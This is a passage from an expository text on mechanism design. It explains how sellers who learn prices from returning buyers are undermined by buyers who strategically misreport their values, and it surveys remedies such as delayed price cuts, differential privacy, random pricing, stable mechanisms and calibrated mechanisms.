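Imitation worked better in the common-pool game. Real groups under the learned rule closely matched the simulated ones in earnings, inequality and how long the pool lasted. This was a demanding test, since the rule differed from those in the training data. However, the researchers had collected that data under many mixtures of equal and proportional shares, so it included people's responses to a range of incentives.

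A designer can also change the rule a little at a time and collect new data after each change. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the investment game, starting with a random rule. Each group played two games under that rule and voted for the game it preferred, so the votes depended only on chance differences between the games. The researchers trained imitation networks on these games and votes, improved the rule by having it compete with copies of itself for simulated votes, and tested the new version on new people.

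They repeated this seven times with 1,656 participants, at a cost of about $40,000. People's behaviour changed as the rules changed, and networks trained on earlier rounds became steadily worse at predicting later ones. The researchers therefore limited how much the rule could change before they collected more data. Smaller changes keep the predictions reliable but require more rounds of data collection.

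The final rule was similar to the one from the earlier study, although the researchers used only about a quarter as much data and didn't need to choose a strong rival for training. It won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.06).

Balaguer and colleagues caution that their method is suitable only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people. In the investment game, a bad rule costs a participant part of a small bonus. A government that began with random taxes could do serious harm before collecting enough data to improve them. The researchers suggest starting from a rule trained in simulation and ruling out harmful policies in advance, but to rule them out, the designer must already know something about what would harm people.

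## What happens when agents know that the designer is learning?

Balaguer and colleagues tested each new version of their redistribution rule on new people, so no participant could gain by misleading the network. But when a seller learns from returning customers, those who know that their choices affect future prices may act as if they value the product less than they do.

Suppose a seller offers the same product in each of ten rounds to a buyer who values it at €1 each time. The first price is €0.60. If the buyer accepts, the seller keeps that price. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer values the product at less than €0.60 and charges €0.20 from then on. The buyer gains 10 × €0.40 = €4 by accepting every time, but 9 × €0.80 = €7.20 by refusing the first offer and accepting the rest. The refusal reduces the seller's revenue from €6 to €1.80 and leads the seller to underestimate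 the buyer's value. Later rounds don't correct the error, because someone who valued the product at €0.30 would also accept €0.20 every time.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions behave strategically and that this reduces the seller's revenue. Many methods for learning from behaviour assume that agents do not act this way. The convergence theorem for the Pareto gap, for example, holds only if agents ignore how their play affects later updates.

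### Patient and impatient buyers

A standard no-regret pricing algorithm earns almost as much as the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual choices. This guarantee is of little use against a strategic buyer. If the buyer refuses everything above €0.01, the best fixed price in hindsight is €0.01, and a seller who ends up charging €0.01 has almost no regret. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who truthfully accepts any price up to its value.

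Whether a buyer gains by refusing depends on its patience. The table shows what the buyer in the example earns if the seller lowers the price only after one, three or six refusals. In the last column, the buyer discounts the future by 20% per round, so €1 in the next round is worth €0.80 now.

| What the buyer does | Earnings without discounting | Earnings with 20% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts €0.60 throughout | €4.00 | €1.79 |
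| Refuses once, then pays €0.20 | €7.20 | €2.77 |
| Refuses three times, then pays €0.20 | €5.60 | €1.62 |
| Refuses six times, then pays €0.20 | €3.20 | €0.62 |

Waiting for three refusals is enough to make the impatient buyer honest, but the patient one still gains by refusing. Over 1,000 rounds, the seller would have to wait for more than 500 refusals from the patient buyer, but only four from the impatient one.

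Amin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem. They add up the buyer's discount factors over all T rounds and call the sum the buyer's horizon. A buyer who discounts by 20% per round has a horizon of at most 5 (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), while a buyer who doesn't discount has a horizon of T. If values lie between €0 and €1, then for any pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least €1/12 times the horizon. Against a buyer who doesn't discount, the seller can therefore lose at least 8 cents per round on average, however long the relationship lasts.

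The proof treats the whole relationship as a single sale. A patient buyer can decide at the start to act throughout as if its value were different, so the pricing algorithm in effect offers a menu of purchases and payments. No such menu collects the full value from every possible buyer, because buyers with high values can choose options meant for buyers with lower values.

If the buyer is impatient and its value stays the same, the seller can learn. Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal, and keeps the first price the buyer accepts. For a given discount rate, strategic regret over T rounds grows as √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) prove in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that no algorithm of this type can improve on √T, even against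 a truthful buyer.

A binary search, which halves the range of possible values at each step, finds a truthful buyer's value much faster. But a single lie from a strategic buyer can push the price below half the buyer's value. Mohri and Muñoz Medina combine a fast search with a delay, repeating each refused price for several rounds before trying a lower one, as in the table. Strategic regret then grows only slightly faster than log T.

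Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, reduces the seller's regret from √T to log log T, the best possible rate even against truthful buyers. One of the algorithms never lowers its price, so a buyer can't get a better offer by refusing. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log log T is less than 3, ignoring constants.

### When both sides are equally patient

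A seller who knows the distribution of values and discounts the future at the same rate as the buyer gains nothing by learning the buyer's individual value. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, prove that charging Myerson's price in every round is then optimal. Demanding one large payment at the start for all the rounds is equally good. With a value uniform on [0, 1] and ten rounds without discounting, charging €0.50 per round earns €2.50 in total on average. Asking for €5 at the start also earns €2.50 on average, because the same buyers accept.

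The seller can do better than a constant price when one side is more patient than the other. If the seller is more patient, it can profit from adjusting prices to the buyer's choices. If the buyer is more patient, the seller can benefit from taking the money early, which requires no learning. When the seller discounts by 20% per round and the buyer doesn't discount, the constant price in the example is worth €1.12 to the seller, while the payment at the start is still worth €2.50.

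*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the result for equal patience the No Learning Theorem and shows that it depends on special features of pricing. In one example, a buyer's value is €8, €35 or €96 with equal probability, but the seller can charge only €22, €40 or €61. The best constant policy charges €22 with probability 2/3 and €61 with probability 1/3, and the buyer must decide whether to buy before seeing the price. The price averages €35, so buyers with the two higher values accept, and revenue averages €23.33 per round.

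Over two rounds, the seller can earn more by charging €61 first and switching to the random price only after a refusal. A buyer with a value of €96 earns 2 × €35 = €70 by accepting twice and €96 − €35 = €61 by refusing first, so it accepts. Revenue rises to €26.17 per round, which is still less than the €32 the seller could earn if it could charge €96.

Albert and colleagues also study other games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower with private preferences responds. If the followers' payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. The leader promises to use what it has learned only in the last round, so a follower who imitates another type loses something in every earlier round and can gain only in the last. This approach doesn't work in ordinary pricing, because at the best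 fixed price some type of buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing, and can imitate others without losing anything.

The argument depends on the leader keeping its promise. Without that commitment, economists expect a ratchet effect, in which firms or workers hold back because good results would bring more demanding targets later.

### Remedies and what they cost

A seller can remove a buyer's reason to lie by setting that buyer's price from other buyers' choices. As Amin and colleagues note, a seller who meets a new buyer in every round does this automatically. With returning buyers, the seller must ignore each buyer's own history, which may be the best guide to that buyer's value. If everyone else values the product at €0.30, a buyer who values it at €1 will never pay more than about €0.30. In an auction, bidders may also try to influence each other's prices. If A's bids determine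 B's reserve price, A can bid high to exclude B from later auctions and win them more cheaply.

Sellers have also used partial versions of this remedy. According to *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (2020), Ostrovsky and Schwarz left the highest bid in each auction out of their estimates, so a winner's bid had no effect on future reserve prices. The seller must then correct for the missing bids. With two bidders and values uniform on [0, 1], the average of the remaining bids is 1/3, while the average value is 1/2. Pooling several keywords also reduces each advertiser's influence, but makes the reserve prices fit each keyword less well.

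Differential privacy is a more general way to limit an agent's influence. It was developed to protect people in a database by adding enough random noise that changing one person's data barely affects the probability of any result. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) uses its techniques to set prices so that a single bid has little effect on later prices.

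They also charge a random price in some rounds to make lying costly. Suppose a buyer who values the product at €0.80 bids €0.50, and the price is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1. The price falls between the bid and the value 30% of the time, and the buyer then misses an average gain of €0.15. The lie costs an average of 0.30 × €0.15 = €0.045 in such a round. A lie half as large would cost a quarter as much, so buyers may still understate their values slightly.

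The seller's total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average loss per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The method also requires either impatient buyers or a market so large that no buyer takes part in a substantial share of the rounds. Buyers must not see each other's bids or results, because otherwise one buyer's lie could change how others bid later.

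Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, limit buyers' influence on later prices by having the seller learn from only a few secretly selected rounds. In the ten-round example, suppose the seller has a 10% chance of using the buyer's first answer and otherwise keeps the price at €0.60. Refusing the first offer costs the buyer €0.40 immediately. It has a 10% chance of saving €0.40 in each of the nine later rounds, so the expected saving is €0.36 and the buyer does better to accept.

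Their mechanism also uses occasional random prices, and it keeps bids close to true values in every Nash equilibrium. But learning can be extremely slow. If buyers discount by 10% per round and the seller charges random prices in 10% of rounds, the seller learns from only about one round in 18 million under the formula in the proof. The seller could learn from more rounds, but would lose the guarantee.

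Large populations help the seller because a buyer who lowers a common price shares the benefit with everyone else. If the buyer in the example returned for only one of the nine later rounds, it would give up €0.40 by refusing and gain only €0.40 later, so it would have no reason to refuse. For this to work, the seller must charge everyone the same price, even if it could earn more by charging some buyers more than others.

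*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) points out that naive buyers, who do not manipulate prices themselves, make other buyers' strategic refusals more convincing, because the seller knows that some refusals are honest. The seller may then do best to learn slowly or to commit not to learn at all.

### When the current rule hides a better one

Even if agents are honest, a designer may keep a bad rule because it sees only how they respond to that rule. A seller who charges €1 learns how many buyers will pay €1 but not how many would pay €4. In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) ask which mechanisms generate data that give the designer no reason to change them.

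They call a mechanism stable if, under at least one distribution of valuations that fits these data, no other incentive-compatible mechanism would give the designer a higher expected payoff. The definition assumes that the designer knows how agents choose their responses and has run the mechanism long enough to know how common each response is.

The ordinary revelation principle isn't enough to study stability, because it replaces a posted price with a mechanism in which buyers report their exact values, and a designer who saw those reports would learn the whole distribution of values. Feng and Liu therefore add a filter between the reports and the designer. If a buyer reports a value of €4 and the price is €1, the buyer gets the product for €1, but the designer sees only that the value is at least €1.

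By their fictitious revelation principle, every incentive-compatible mechanism has a filtered version of this kind, with the same outcomes and the same information about the distribution, so they can study all mechanisms in one form. The converse holds if the filter is deterministic but can fail if it is random. An agent in a real mechanism can pick whichever message suits it best, while in the filtered version it can only choose a report and accept the random message that follows.

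Stability alone rules out very little. Suppose values are uniform on [0, 1] and the seller charges €0.20. Then 80% of buyers accept, as they would if 80% valued the product at exactly €0.20 and the rest at nothing. If those were the buyers' values, €0.20 would be the best price, so it is stable. But with the actual uniform values, it earns only €0.16 per buyer, while €0.50 would earn €0.25. The same reasoning makes every other price stable too.

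Feng and Liu then define a mechanism as robustly stable if it remains stable when the designer learns the true distribution over any set of valuations that covers a small enough share of agents. In the example, the seller might learn that 5% of buyers have values between €0.20 and €0.25. It would then know that 75% would pay €0.25, and that this price would earn almost €0.19 per buyer, so it would raise the price. Learning the distribution for an even smaller share of buyers would have the same effect.

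A posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, meaning that no slightly higher or lower price would earn more. This theorem assumes that values vary continuously over the whole range and that revenue doesn't switch between rising and falling infinitely often as the price changes. If revenue has a single peak, as with uniformly distributed values, only optimal mechanisms are robustly stable. The seller's price is then the optimal price in Myerson's theory, even though the seller never knew the distribution.

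If revenue peaks at more than one price, a seller can keep charging the wrong one. Suppose about 70% of buyers value a product at around €1 and 30% at around €4, with a few buyers at every value in between. A price of about €1 earns €1 per buyer, and a price of about €4 earns 0.3 × €4 = €1.20, or 20% more. But a seller who charges €1 has no reason to raise the price slightly, because most of the larger group would stop buying. A little information about the other group would not help either. If the seller learned that at least 2% of buyers would pay €4, it could count on only €0.08 per buyer at that price. To have a reason to switch, it would need to know that more than a quarter of buyers would pay €4.

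The seller could find out by testing a price far from the current one. Offering the product at €4 to 1% of buyers would cost about 1% of revenue even if they all refused. But returning buyers could spoil the test. Someone who values the product at €4 loses nothing by refusing to buy it for €4, and refusing protects a gain of €3 on every later purchase.

### When agents learn about the designer

A mechanism may also depend on information that only the designer has, such as a platform's data on demand. People who use the mechanism repeatedly can infer this information from their own outcomes. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) gives an example in which demand is equally likely to be low or high, and only the seller knows which it is. A buyer values the product at €1 with probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high, and at €0.50 otherwise.

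The seller gives the product away when demand is low and charges €1.50 when it is high. The buyer must agree to take part before learning the price. A buyer with a value of €1 considers high demand twice as likely as low demand, so expects to pay 2/3 × €1.50 = €1. A buyer with a value of €0.50 expects to pay 1/3 × €1.50 = €0.50. Both are just willing to take part, and the seller collects the product's entire value to the buyer, €0.75 on average. The scheme relies on the correlation between the buyer's value and demand, and Crémer and McLean's side bets rely on a similar one.

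The scheme works only once. If the level of demand stays the same, the buyer can infer all later prices from the first one. The buyer then keeps taking the product when it is free and never returns when it costs €1.50, so the seller earns nothing after the first round.

Doval and Smolin therefore require that agents remain honest and willing to take part after they learn how their reports lead to outcomes. Doval and Smolin prove that if the designer's information doesn't affect how much agents value each outcome, the designer can do no better than to reveal that information and use the best mechanism for each case. In the example, the seller would charge €0.50 when demand is low and €1 when it is high, and earn €0.58 on average instead of €0.75.

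They also show that their requirement describes exactly what a designer can achieve in the long run when one infinitely patient agent keeps using the same mechanism. Making the rule depend on the agent's history only helps the designer catch an agent whose reports don't match the known frequencies, such as one who claims a low value in 90% of rounds when low values occur in a third of them. It doesn't help the designer hide its information.

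### What fixed rules avoid

An analytical mechanism prevents agents from manipulating future rules only if past reports don't shape those rules. Suppose a bidder who values an item at €1 has no rivals in a second-price auction with a reserve price of €0.10. If the reserve price is fixed, the bidder gains nothing by lying. But if the seller sets the next reserve price at 60% of the last bid, a bid of €1 raises it to €0.60, while a bid of €0.20 raises it only to €0.12. The bidder pays €0.10 for the current item either way, so the lie costs nothing. Bidders can therefore gain by lying over a series of auctions even though each auction is truthful on its own. Huang, Liu and Wang note that even when the rules are fixed, a bid can affect how rivals behave in later rounds.

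A seller who fixes a price in advance may also have the wrong prior. The earlier seller, for example, charged 1/2 because it believed that values were uniform on [0, 1], when they were uniform on [0, 2]. If that seller meets many buyers, it will notice that 75% of them accept instead of the expected 50% and discover its mistake. But if the same buyers return and expect the seller to use the acceptance rate to set later prices, they again have a reason to refuse.
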